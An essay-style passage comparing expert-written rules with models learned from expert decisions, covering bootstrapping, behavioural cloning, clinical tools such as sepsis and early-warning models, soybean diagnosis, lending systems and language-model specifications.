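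Consistency may not be the whole explanation. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even weighted sums with random weights beat real judges, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. If so, much of the benefit comes from adding up sensible factors consistently, and the expert's particular weights matter less than their knowledge of which factors to include. The Plymouth results suggest the same.

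Goldberg's data also show why testing on new cases matters. He had 200 patients at the setting where the psychologists did best. When he fitted the formulas to all 200 and tested them on the same patients, every formula beat its psychologist. When he fitted them to only 33 patients and tested them on the other 167, the formulas beat their psychologists in 62% of the comparisons.

A formula that copies an expert is limited because it repeats any mistake the expert makes consistently. Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than copying a typical psychologist, but it takes 29 people to rate each patient. The formula fitted to the diagnoses worked better than either. Goldberg therefore recommended bootstrapping only where there are no reliable outcomes to learn from.

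Later research supports his result, but the gain is smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from forecasting share prices to predicting violence among psychiatric patients. On average, the formula's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than the person's. By their count, the formulas did better in 42 tasks, but their list of individual results, rounded to two decimal places, shows 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. The average gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and in medicine it was about zero.

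Kaufmann and Wittmann also reanalyzed some of the tasks, correcting for measurement error and similar distortions, and found an average gain of 0.23 overall and 0.35 in medicine. Those corrections estimate the gain with perfect measurements, so the uncorrected figures are probably a better guide to what a hospital would get. Most of the studies also gave people only written profiles, whereas an expert at the bedside has information that the formula lacks, such as how the patient looks.

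A hospital shouldn't count on a model that copies its specialists to outperform them. But a model that roughly matches a good specialist is still useful at night, when the specialist is asleep.

### Small errors over many decisions

Behavioural cloning extends the same idea to any kind of decision and any kind of model. The builders collect N pairs, each made up of a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. They then look for the model π, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, with the lowest average mismatch:

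average mismatch = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The penalty ℓ can simply be 0 when the model's action matches the expert's and 1 when it doesn't. Bootstrapping is the case where the model is a weighted sum and the penalty is the squared difference. The Korean triage model that learned to reproduce staff decisions is also a clone in this sense.

The average is limited because it covers only situations the expert reached. Suppose experienced nurses always keep one operating room free, but a scheduling tool books the last one. When an emergency arrives, no room is free. This never happened in the records, so the tool has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

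Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how much a clone's errors can add up when they affect later situations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose the clone has error rate e in the expert's situations and makes T decisions in a row, each with a loss of at most 1. Its expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 20, that is 0.01 × 400 = 4. If errors didn't affect later situations, the figure would be eT, or 0.2.

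The larger figure follows if all the errors fall on the first decision. An average error rate of 1% over 20 decisions could mean that the tool has a 20% chance of getting the first one wrong and never errs after that. If a wrong first decision ruins all 20, the expected number of bad decisions is 20% of 20, or 4. The number is lower if the errors are spread evenly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a learner that has the same chance of error at every step and never recovers from its first mistake. With these numbers, it would make about two bad decisions on average, still ten times as many as if each error affected only one decision.

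Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The builders let the learned model act, record the situations it reaches and ask the expert what they would have done in each. They add those answers to the data, refit the model and repeat. The extra cost then grows roughly as u × e × T, where e is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. When an expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, u is small, and with u = 1 the extra cost is about 0.2 again. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage.

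Later theory makes plain copying look better in some settings and worse in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the performance gap between the copy and the expert can grow only in proportion to T, even without interactive correction. Their result needs an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, one model for every step that is capable of matching the expert, and a training penalty based on how unlikely the model rated the expert's actual choice. They also showed that growth with T² can be unavoidable when the expert's choices vary, as those of Goldberg's psychologists did. When actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that recording the expert for longer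 does not help.

All these results describe a model that acts by itself, whereas a decision-support tool only recommends. For a single decision, such as a triage level, T is 1 and errors can't compound. For a series of decisions, e is the error rate after the person has stepped in. If a nurse catches nine out of ten wrong recommendations, e falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the worst case falls from 4 to 0.4. If the nurse accepts every recommendation, the worst case stays at 4, because the tool is in effect acting alone.

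Overruling a recommendation also produces the kind of example that DAgger trains on, an expert's choice in a situation that the tool helped to create. But when a nurse accepts bad advice without thinking, the record looks the same as an expert's choice. A hospital that retrains its tool on such records teaches it to repeat its own recommendations. If the hospital records which decisions followed a recommendation, and what the recommendation was, the builders can at least look for the problem.

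### Scheduling a labour ward

On a labour ward in Boston, a resource nurse assigns each patient a room and a nurse. The ward has about 10 nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients at a time, and conditions keep changing. There are far too many possible schedules for a computer to check them all, yet experienced nurses manage. They have difficulty explaining how they do it, so the ward is a natural place to try learning from observation.

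In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) worked with the ward's staff for a year to develop a realistic simulation of the ward. Seven expert resource nurses then played it for a total of two and a half hours, making more than 3,013 decisions over 60 hours of simulated time.

The researchers got more out of this small set of data by also learning from the options the nurses turned down. Whenever a nurse chose an action, the program compared it with each available alternative. If a nurse sent a patient to room 4 when rooms 6 and 9 were also free, the program recorded that the nurse preferred 4 to 6 and 4 to 9, along with how the options differed. From these comparisons it built a decision tree that predicts which of any two options a nurse would prefer. To make a recommendation, the program compares all the options in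 pairs and picks the one with the most support.

Fifteen other nurses then played the same simulation with advice from the tool. Each time a patient arrived, the tool suggested a ward, a bed and a nurse, and the player accepted or rejected the suggestion. Every nurse played once with good advice (the tool's highest-ranked option) and once with bad advice (an option from the bottom of its ranking). The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88%).

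This shows that the tool had learned preferences that other nurses on the ward shared, but it isn't evidence that patients would do better, because the researchers measured agreement and no real patients took part. The bad advice was also very bad, and some was impossible to carry out. In practice, a learned tool is more likely to offer plausible advice that is slightly wrong, which is much harder to reject.

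*Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a related experiment in which 24 doctors and nurses received similar advice, sometimes from a small talking robot and sometimes from a computer. The doctors and nurses accepted about 90% of the good recommendations. In a later pilot demonstration on a real labour ward, a robot read the current state of the ward and offered suggestions to the resource nurses.

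The first Gombolay paper also gives an example of choosing which performances to learn from. The researchers trained the same kind of model on a game in which players defend a ship from missiles, using only games in which the ship had survived every attack. The model averaged 87,540 points on new scenarios, against 74,728 for the human players, and it beat their average in 12 of 16 scenarios. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since it had learned from the best games and the human average included the poor ones. But this is also a good argument for the approach, because builders who can tell good performances from bad ones can train a model on only the good ones.

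### Passing on the habits of good agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports a larger test, with real work instead of a simulation. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an assistant built on a language model. The assistant suggested replies during live conversations with customers, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, along with information about each one's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer.

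The company introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

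One would expect that pattern if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits. New agents got suggestions they wouldn't have thought of, but the best agents got a version of what they already knew and had to read it while talking to a customer. The study also found some evidence that the assistance helped agents learn, which is encouraging given the worry that such tools stop people from developing their own skills.

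*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports less encouraging results. The assistant improved agents' interactions with customers but not the underlying rate at which problems were resolved, and it disrupted the top agents' work. The settings differ, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied long technical conversations with business customers. Still, in both studies the best agents, whose work was the most useful for training the tool, benefited least from it. An employer who makes everyone follow the suggestions may even end up with worse training examples, because the next version of the tool will learn from what the best agents do now.

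### When several motives fit the same decisions

A record shows what an expert did but not why, and different reasons can lead to the same decision for years before a case arises in which they lead to different decisions.

The Plymouth doctors who were reluctant to prescribe to smokers had different reasons, but the records show only that smokers got fewer prescriptions. If a patient had tried hard to quit several times and failed, a doctor who objected to patients making no effort might well prescribe, while one who thought the drug was wasted on smokers would not. A model fitted to the earlier cases has learned only that smoking counts against a prescription, so it will treat this patient like any other smoker, whatever the doctors would have wanted.

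Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover the goal behind an expert's behaviour. Gombolay and colleagues describe it in their labour-ward paper as finding a reward function, a score for each situation or action, that would produce the expert's decisions. Many reward functions would produce the same decisions, so the goal remains ambiguous. Even a function that rates every outcome as equally good fits any behaviour, because no decision could then be a mistake. Researchers have to add assumptions to rule out implausible reward functions, and they can't use the data to check whether those assumptions are right.

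More records of an expert's decisions help identify the motive behind them only if they include cases where the possible motives would lead to different decisions. Those cases are often rare, and asking the expert about one is usually quicker than collecting more records. Demonstrations for language models are ambiguous in the same way, which is one reason developers also write down principles.

### When the record lacks what the expert saw

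During the labour-ward experiment, the nurses sometimes rejected advice that looked good to the researchers. Only one room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, so a patient with a heart condition was better off there. The nurses knew this, but nobody had told the researchers, and the tool's data didn't include it. As a result, the tool sometimes recommended a worse room for these patients.

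The builders can easily fix this fault by adding the missing information to the data, but finding it required nurses who knew the ward. A nurse on a first shift might have accepted the same advice because it broke no rule and came from a tool that was usually right.

Missing information can also distort how the model uses the information it has. For example, a triage nurse may rate patients with grey faces as more urgent, in a hospital whose records have no field for skin colour. If grey faces are more common among old patients, the nurse will tend to rate old patients as urgent, and the model will learn to give extra weight to age. It may match the nurse fairly well on average, but it will rate healthy-looking old patients as more urgent than the nurse would, and grey-faced young patients as less urgent.

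Builders can't list everything an expert notices, because some of that knowledge is tacit. But they can show experts the tool's odd recommendations and ask what is wrong with each one, since people who can't describe their own method are often good at spotting why someone else's answer is wrong.

### Cost in place of illness

Sometimes the records lack the information the builders want, so the builders use a substitute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case in which the substitute was money.

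American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complicated needs. To find those patients, many used a commercial tool that scored each person's risk. The tool's developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. This seems reasonable, since sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers keep very good records of costs. The data didn't include the patient's race.

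Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with measures of actual illness at one large hospital system. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. They had 26% more chronic conditions at the score where the system automatically considered a patient for the programme. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients had more trouble getting care, and there was evidence that they were treated differently when they got it.

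The tool predicted costs accurately for both groups, so testing its predictions would not have revealed the problem. The mistake was using predicted costs to judge who needed help. Two equally sick people can have very different medical bills if one of them can't get time off work to see a doctor, and a tool that predicts bills will rate that person as needing less help. The researchers estimated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

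They also worked with the developer on a replacement that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The fix required only a different choice of what to predict, not a new kind of model or new patients. That choice is a central piece of explicit guidance in a learned tool. Somebody decided to use cost as a measure of need, and it would have been worth writing that decision down and asking a few doctors about it.

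### Sepsis and the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Early antibiotics can save a patient's life, so hospitals want a tool that warns them before the signs are obvious. They have plenty of records to train one on, but the doctors' own suspicions shaped much of what those records contain.

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, measures lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), and starts fluids and antibiotics. These steps go into the record, often before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A model can then predict sepsis quite well from these entries, but its warning is useless because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

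Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered for a widely used model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. When they counted all predictions made before a patient met the definition of sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.62. When they counted only predictions made before staff had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, while staff could still have learned something new from a warning, the AUC fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

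Epic has since changed the model. STAT reported in 2022 that the company was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients. Other sepsis tools have better evidence behind them. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals for whom a system called TREWS had raised an alert before anyone gave antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate among sepsis patients at two emergency departments in San Diego fell by 1.9 percentage points after the introduction of a model called COMPOSER.

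Neither study assigned patients at random. Staff may respond faster to patients whose illness is easier to treat, and care in San Diego may have been improving anyway. But both studies tested whether patients did better when the tool alerted staff early, which is closer to what matters. A hospital considering any sepsis model should ask for its accuracy before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, because a single figure for the whole stay can obscure the difference between 0.62 and 0.47.

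The same kind of confusion can hide a danger completely. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. In both cases the records describe the illness and the doctors' response to it together, and the model cannot separate the two unless its builders account for when each event happened.

### Recording office workers

The nurses in the labour-ward study agreed to play a simulation with imaginary patients. Companies that want to automate office work need far more data than such a simulation provides, and some have started collecting it from their own staff.

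In April 2026, Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to record how they worked. According to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), the software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work applications and websites. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The company said its models performed poorly at basic actions such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help just by doing their usual work.

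The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, gave employees little choice. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when one asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop." Others asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health or financial information, since the software could record them using Gmail. Bosworth suggested they avoid checking personal email at work. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and wouldn't use the data in performance reviews. It didn't run the programme in Europe, where privacy and employment law prevent this kind of tracking.

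That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, and leave another 6,000 jobs unfilled. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Staff were understandably uneasy about supplying the examples. Meta didn't ask for their agreement, which would have meant little anyway if the alternative was losing their jobs.

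A recording of an employee's screen may also contain a customer's complaint, details of a colleague's medical leave or a message from someone outside the company, and none of those people chose to take part. OpenAI faced a similar problem when, as Roytburg notes, it reportedly asked contractors in January 2026 to upload real documents from their previous jobs. It told them to remove confidential material first, which left each contractor to judge what a former employer would consider confidential.

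The recordings also have technical limits. They are useful for learning how people operate software, since nearly everything relevant happens on the screen, but much less useful for learning judgement. A log can show that an insurance clerk opened a claim, scrolled for two minutes and clicked "approve", but not which detail settled the matter or what the clerk had heard on the phone beforehand. People who know they are being recorded may also work differently, by sticking to the official procedure or avoiding awkward cases. An employer who wants to capture good judgement would probably learn more from a few willing experts who can point out when the recording is misleading than from thousands of people who had no choice about being recorded.

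## Experiments that compare stated rules with learned ones

An organisation that can record its experts can usually interview them too, so it could build a tool each way and test both on the same cases to see which is better. Ben-David and Frank (2009) point out in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* that few organisations will pay for the same tool twice. Such comparisons are therefore rare, and the best known is about soybeans.

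### Seventeen soybean diseases

Researchers at the University of Illinois built a program called PLANT/ds to help farmers identify 17 common soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes how they gave it two separate sets of rules. Both sets used the same 41 facts about the plant and its surroundings, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. The researchers chose facts that a grower could report without special training or a microscope.

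The researchers wrote the first set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose each disease. A learning program produced the second set from a few hundred cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed.

Under the experts' rules, significant conditions make up 80% of a disease's score and confirmatory conditions make up 20%. Each part is scored as the average over its conditions, most of which count as 1 if the plant meets them and 0 if it doesn't.

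Suppose a grower reports a problem in August. Rainfall and temperature are normal, whole fields are damaged, and plants are losing leaves early. The leaves have mildew on the upper surface and spots without yellow halos. The powdery mildew rule has three significant conditions (August or September, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper surface), and this case meets all three. It meets one of the two confirmatory conditions (temperature at least normal) but not the other (rainfall below normal). The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

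The rule for downy mildew requires mildew on the lower surface of the leaf. The case fails that condition but meets the other significant ones, and it meets one of two confirmatory conditions. Michalski and colleagues put the significant part at 0.86, or six conditions out of seven, which gives 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. (The rule as printed has eight conditions, which would make the score 0.80.)

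The program discards any disease that scores below 0.65, then lists the top disease and any other within 0.2 of it. Here it would suggest powdery mildew, with downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface instead, powdery mildew would fall to 0.64 and downy mildew would rise to 0.9, so the program would suggest only downy mildew. A grower who mixed up the two sides of a leaf could therefore get the wrong diagnosis with no alternative listed.

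The researchers ran both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| Result | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease came first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease was among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| Program suggested nothing | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules put the wrong disease first, or suggested nothing, in about 96 cases, compared with about 8 for the learned rules. But the experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease somewhere. The pathologists evidently knew which signs went with which disease, but their rules were much worse at deciding between diseases that share signs. The Plymouth doctors had similar trouble combining risks.

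The learned rules were also readable, so the farmers didn't have to give up explanations to get the extra accuracy. One rule diagnoses purple seed stain when either of two sets of conditions is met. The shorter set requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and doesn't mention purple. That may be enough to separate purple seed stain from the other 16 diseases, but the rule could easily mistake an eighteenth disease that also damaged the seeds for purple seed stain, a problem a pathologist could notice by reading the rule.

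### Doubts about the soybean result

Michalski and colleagues don't say whether the 340 test cases were separate from the cases the program learned from. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), a set of notes on the archived data, lists another study that trained on 290 cases and tested on 340. The matching number of test cases is evidence, but not proof, that the original experiment also kept its training and test cases separate.

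The percentages seem to come from an earlier paper, first published in 1980 and reprinted as Michalski and Chilausky (1999). *An overview of some recent machine learning research and applications* (Metfessel and O'Rorke, 1990) attributes a result of 98% against 72% to the 1980 paper. According to Mooney (1990), who had worked with several versions of the data, the 1980 paper covered only 15 diseases. The 1983 article may therefore describe an enlarged system alongside results from a smaller one.

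Marion Edwards tried to reproduce the published scores of the experts' rules but could not, according to Edwards's notes, which Bloedorn (1992) relays in *Soybean data explanation*. Edwards suspected that the public archive held different data from the original experiment. In 144 archived cases, the stem was listed as normal even though the plant had fallen over.

Edwards also found problems in the experts' rules. The rule for one root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten archived cases of it had above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or lower. Edwards couldn't tell which was right, because one version of the data fitted the experts' rule and the other fitted the learned one. If someone reversed a sign while turning the pathologists' statements into rules, the experiment partly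 measured how accurately those statements were translated.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995) note in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program started with some knowledge supplied by experts, so the winner was already a mixture of the two methods. The researchers also chose the cutoffs and the ways of combining scores by trial and error, separately for each set of rules. If they used the same 340 cases for this, both sets would probably do worse on new plants.

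None of these doubts easily explains a gap of 26 percentage points, so the learned rules were probably better at picking the right disease, though it is hard to say how much better.

### Students who graded lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel ran a comparison in which the learning programs got no help from experts. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale. Each lecturer had four ratings, for content, teaching method, ability to interest students and attitude towards students. The business students then wrote rules for how they had arrived at their grades.

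Most students finished grading in under 20 minutes, but writing the rules took most of them more than an hour. Only 14 of the 39 students who did the grading completed the rules satisfactorily, writing about 13 rules each. For each of these 14, the researchers fitted several models to 70% of the grades and used the other 30% to test both the models and the student's own rules.

The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted grade and the real one, averaged 0.34 for neural networks, 0.57 for weighted sums and 1.36 for the students' rules. (The averages in the article are slightly lower, apparently because the authors divided the total for 14 students by 15.) The neural network had a lower error than the rules for every student, and the weighted sum did for 13 of the 14.

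On average, the students' stated rules predicted the grades they gave less accurately than predicting the average grade every time would have. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so always predicting the average would have produced a mean squared error of about 0.98.

Some of this is due to the study's set-up. The students weren't experienced decision-makers, and the researchers treated their first draft as final, whereas MYCIN's builders tested and revised their rules for years. The study also counts a student's own grade as the correct answer, so it shows that people describe their judgements poorly, but not that those judgements were better than the rules. A student who wrote that attitude should count for a lot, but ignored it while grading, may have stated a better policy than the one they followed.

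People write much better rules when they can look at past cases. In Kattan, Adams and Parks (1993), *A Comparison of Machine Learning with Human Judgment*, teams worked out rules for processing cheques from historical data, with plenty of time and the freedom to sort the records as they liked. On new cases their rules were as accurate as those of two programs that learn decision trees, and more accurate than a neural network. This suggests that relying on introspection handicapped the students more than having to write rules did. Kattan and colleagues instead concluded that engineers with good historical data shouldn't spend time finding rules by hand, because a program would be quicker and just as accurate.

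### A lender's rules against 36 learned models

Ben-David and Frank tested a professionally built system that a leading Israeli financial institution used to grade applicants for consumer loans. Its rules came entirely from human experts. The researchers had 390 of its decisions and the correct grade for each, though they don't explain who decided which grades were correct. They compared the system with 36 learned models, which they left on default settings to imitate a user with no special training. They tested each model only on cases it hadn't learned from.

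| Measure | Lender's system | Best learned model | Rank of the lender's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grades exactly right | 43.3% | 48.7% | 21st of 37 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.312 | 0.329 | 3rd of 37 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 14th of 20 |

The lender's system looks mediocre on the first measure and excellent on the second. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

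kappa = (share right − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The adjustment matters because some grades were much more common than others. A model that gave every applicant the most common grade would be right 29.2% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

One of the models uses a single yes-or-no question, so it can assign only two of the ten possible grades. It still got 47.7% of the grades exactly right, compared with 43.3% for the lender's system. Its kappa of 0.266 implies that it would have got about 29% right by chance, since (0.477 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) is roughly 0.26. The lender's system spread its grades more widely and would have got only about 18% right by chance, so it improved more on chance than the simpler model did.

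No learned model was significantly better than the lender's system on either of these measures, but seven were on the third, mean absolute error. This measure records how far each answer is from the correct one, so confusing the best grade with the worst counts as a larger error than confusing two neighbouring grades. Ben-David and Frank trust it least, because credit officers can say that one applicant is better than another but can't tell a score of 0.83 from 0.82. That is a fair objection to treating grades as exact numbers, but the seven wins deserve more weight than Ben-David and Frank give them, because a lender surely cares whether a mistake is one grade or five, and the other two measures ignore this.

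The methods may have differed in accuracy even though the measured difference wasn't significant. With 390 cases, the margin of error on the system's 43.3% was almost 6 points each way, so the best model's 5-point lead could be real. The system may also have had an advantage, because the institution had collected these cases to test it during construction, and its builders could have adjusted the rules to fit them. The models' default settings worked in the opposite direction.

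Metfessel and O'Rorke describe an older study of credit card applications that found a modest benefit from learning. The existing method and a basic learned decision tree each classified about 80% of applications correctly, while an improved program that trimmed unnecessary branches reached about 85%.

The methods differed more clearly in development time than in accuracy. The Israeli system took a couple of person-years to build, while Ben-David and Frank produced all their models in a few days. But the institution couldn't have started with a learned model because it had no suitable records at the time. Its experts also felt more comfortable with rules they had defined and could control.

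### Rules of thumb as a benchmark

A builder with no expert system to compare a learned model with can still test it against a rule of thumb. Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022) argue in *Decoding human behavior with big data?* that people should accept a complex model only if it matches simple rules in accuracy and transparency.

One study compared two kinds of simple rule with CART, a standard program for learning decision trees, on 64 classification tasks. Tallying counts the reasons for and against a conclusion and gives each reason the same weight. A fast-and-frugal tree uses a few questions in order, and any answer may decide the classification. Both kinds of rule had an average error of 20.9%, against 20.4% for CART. CART tended to do better on easy tasks and the simple rules on hard ones. Dawes's finding about random weights is consistent with these results.

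The researcher Dhami observed several hundred bail hearings in London, where magistrates must consider everything relevant about a defendant. A family of rules that used only three facts correctly predicted 89% of new decisions, compared with 79% for a formula that weighed 25 facts. One of these rules predicts a decision against unconditional bail if the prosecution opposed it, or if the police or an earlier court had imposed conditions.

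The 89% measures how well the rule predicts the magistrates' decisions, not whether they were right about who would reoffend. If the rule describes them accurately, they mostly followed what others had already decided, while believing that they weighed all the evidence. This habit is obvious when the rule is written as three questions, but a complex model trained on the same hearings might well copy it without anyone noticing.

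These results don't quite compare stated rules with learned ones, because researchers can fit a simple rule to data, as Dhami did. CART is also an old method, from 1984, and newer programs that combine many trees are often more accurate. Such a benchmark is mainly useful for helping buyers avoid paying for complexity that adds nothing.

### Early warning scores in 21 hospitals

Electronic records now let researchers calculate a written score and a learned one for the same patient at the same moment. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) did this for patients on ordinary hospital wards, comparing two similar written scores, the modified early warning score (MEWS) and NEWS, with two learned models. The newer model, eCARTv5, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results and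 recent trends.

The researchers trained eCARTv5 on about 900,000 admissions to hospitals in Illinois and tested it on almost 1.8 million admissions to 21 hospitals in other states. Each tool predicted whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The last two columns of the table use each tool's threshold for moderate risk, and "danger" means that either event happened within that time.

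| Tool | AUC | Share of readings before danger that it flagged | Share of flagged readings that preceded danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (learned) | 0.834 | 51.8% | 9.0% |
| eCARTv2 (learned, older and simpler) | 0.775 | 37.4% | 8.2% |
| NEWS (written) | 0.766 | 49.7% | 5.4% |
| MEWS (written) | 0.704 | 38.9% | 5.7% |

At these thresholds, eCARTv5 flagged only slightly more of the dangerous readings than NEWS. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms, about 10 for each correct one, compared with about 18 for NEWS. On a busy ward, staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) developed a learned model at an English hospital trust because the updated version of NEWS raised so many false alarms.

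Earlier studies found a similar gap. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting heart problems in intensive care, summarises a review of six of them. Statistical and learned models had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for point scores. Staff using the models had to check 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with 7.1 for staff using the scores.

Learning from records didn't guarantee an improvement, though. The older eCARTv2 had only a slightly higher AUC than NEWS, and at the moderate threshold it flagged fewer of the dangerous readings. Some of eCARTv5's lead probably comes from its extra information, since a written score uses only a few measurements that a nurse can combine by hand. A written score that included laboratory results might narrow the gap.

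The result held up when the hospitals ran eCARTv5 on live data for another 205,946 admissions, with an AUC of 0.828 against 0.767 for NEWS. Some of the authors work at AgileMD, which sells the tool, and the study measured the accuracy of predictions, not whether patients did better. Even so, this evidence for the learned model is much stronger than the evidence from 340 soybean cases.

### The cases behind an average

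A tool with higher overall accuracy can still be more dangerous. The archived soybean data contain 290 cases of the 15 main diseases, only 10 of them powdery mildew. A tool that identified every other disease perfectly but never recognised powdery mildew would be right in 96.6% of these cases. When Edwards reran the experts' rules, they identified the correct disease in 83% of cases, averaged over the diseases, but accuracy was 100% for brown spot and 50% for phyllosticta leaf spot.

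Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 had an AUC of at least 0.81 in every patient group they examined, including groups defined by age, sex, race and illness. This makes it less likely that the tool performs badly for some group despite its overall AUC. But an AUC for older patients is still an average over those patients, so a hospital can't use it to predict which of them the tool will miss.

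This matters most when a hospital replaces one tool with another. NEWS flagged 49.7% of the readings that came before a death or a move to intensive care, and eCARTv5 flagged 51.8%. They may have flagged nearly all the same readings, in which case switching would lose almost nothing, but the percentages are also consistent with almost no overlap. In that extreme case, up to 48% of these readings would go from flagged to unflagged, even though eCARTv5 is more accurate overall.

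The first possibility is almost certainly closer to the truth, since both tools respond to many of the same vital signs. A hospital can check by running both on its past patients, then asking clinicians to read the records of the patients only the old score would have caught.

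## Language-model assistants: written principles and examples

A language-model assistant can use written guidance and examples together, so its builders have to decide what each should do. Hospitals comparing a written warning score with a learned one, by contrast, choose between two separate tools.

A language model gets most of its knowledge, including a good deal of medicine, from its first round of training on text. That text doesn't settle how the model should behave, because it includes the words of both careful and careless doctors, along with a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

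### Where people can guide an assistant

Developers can then fine-tune the model on demonstrations. They collect or write conversations in which an assistant behaves well, and adjust the model's weights until it produces similar replies. They can also write a specification of how the assistant should behave. They may use it to write better demonstrations or to grade the model's answers, or they may train the model on texts that discuss it. Whoever deploys the assistant can also send the model instructions, such as a triage guideline, with each request. These instructions don't change the weights.

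Written principles and examples take very different amounts of work to change. Suppose a hospital decides that every patient over 70 with chest pain should be at least triage level 2. If the assistant works from written instructions, someone can add a sentence that applies to the next patient. The hospital should still rerun old cases, as MYCIN's builders did, because the new sentence can change how the model treats patients the rule wasn't meant to affect.

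If the assistant learned triage from demonstrations, the hospital has to add new examples that follow the rule, remove old ones that contradict it, and then retrain and retest the model. Retraining is possible only if the hospital has the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

A specification is easy to edit, but the model's behaviour changes only after more training, which is expensive and which, for most assistants, only the developer can do. A general specification would also cover broad matters, such as whose instructions prevail when a hospital and a nurse want different things, rather than specific ones like chest pain.

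### Firm rules and explained judgment

OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. A fairly small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, applies regardless of what anyone asks. A larger set of defaults, on matters such as tone and length, applies until a developer or user asks for something else. For grey areas, the Model Spec includes lists of considerations and short examples of good and bad replies.

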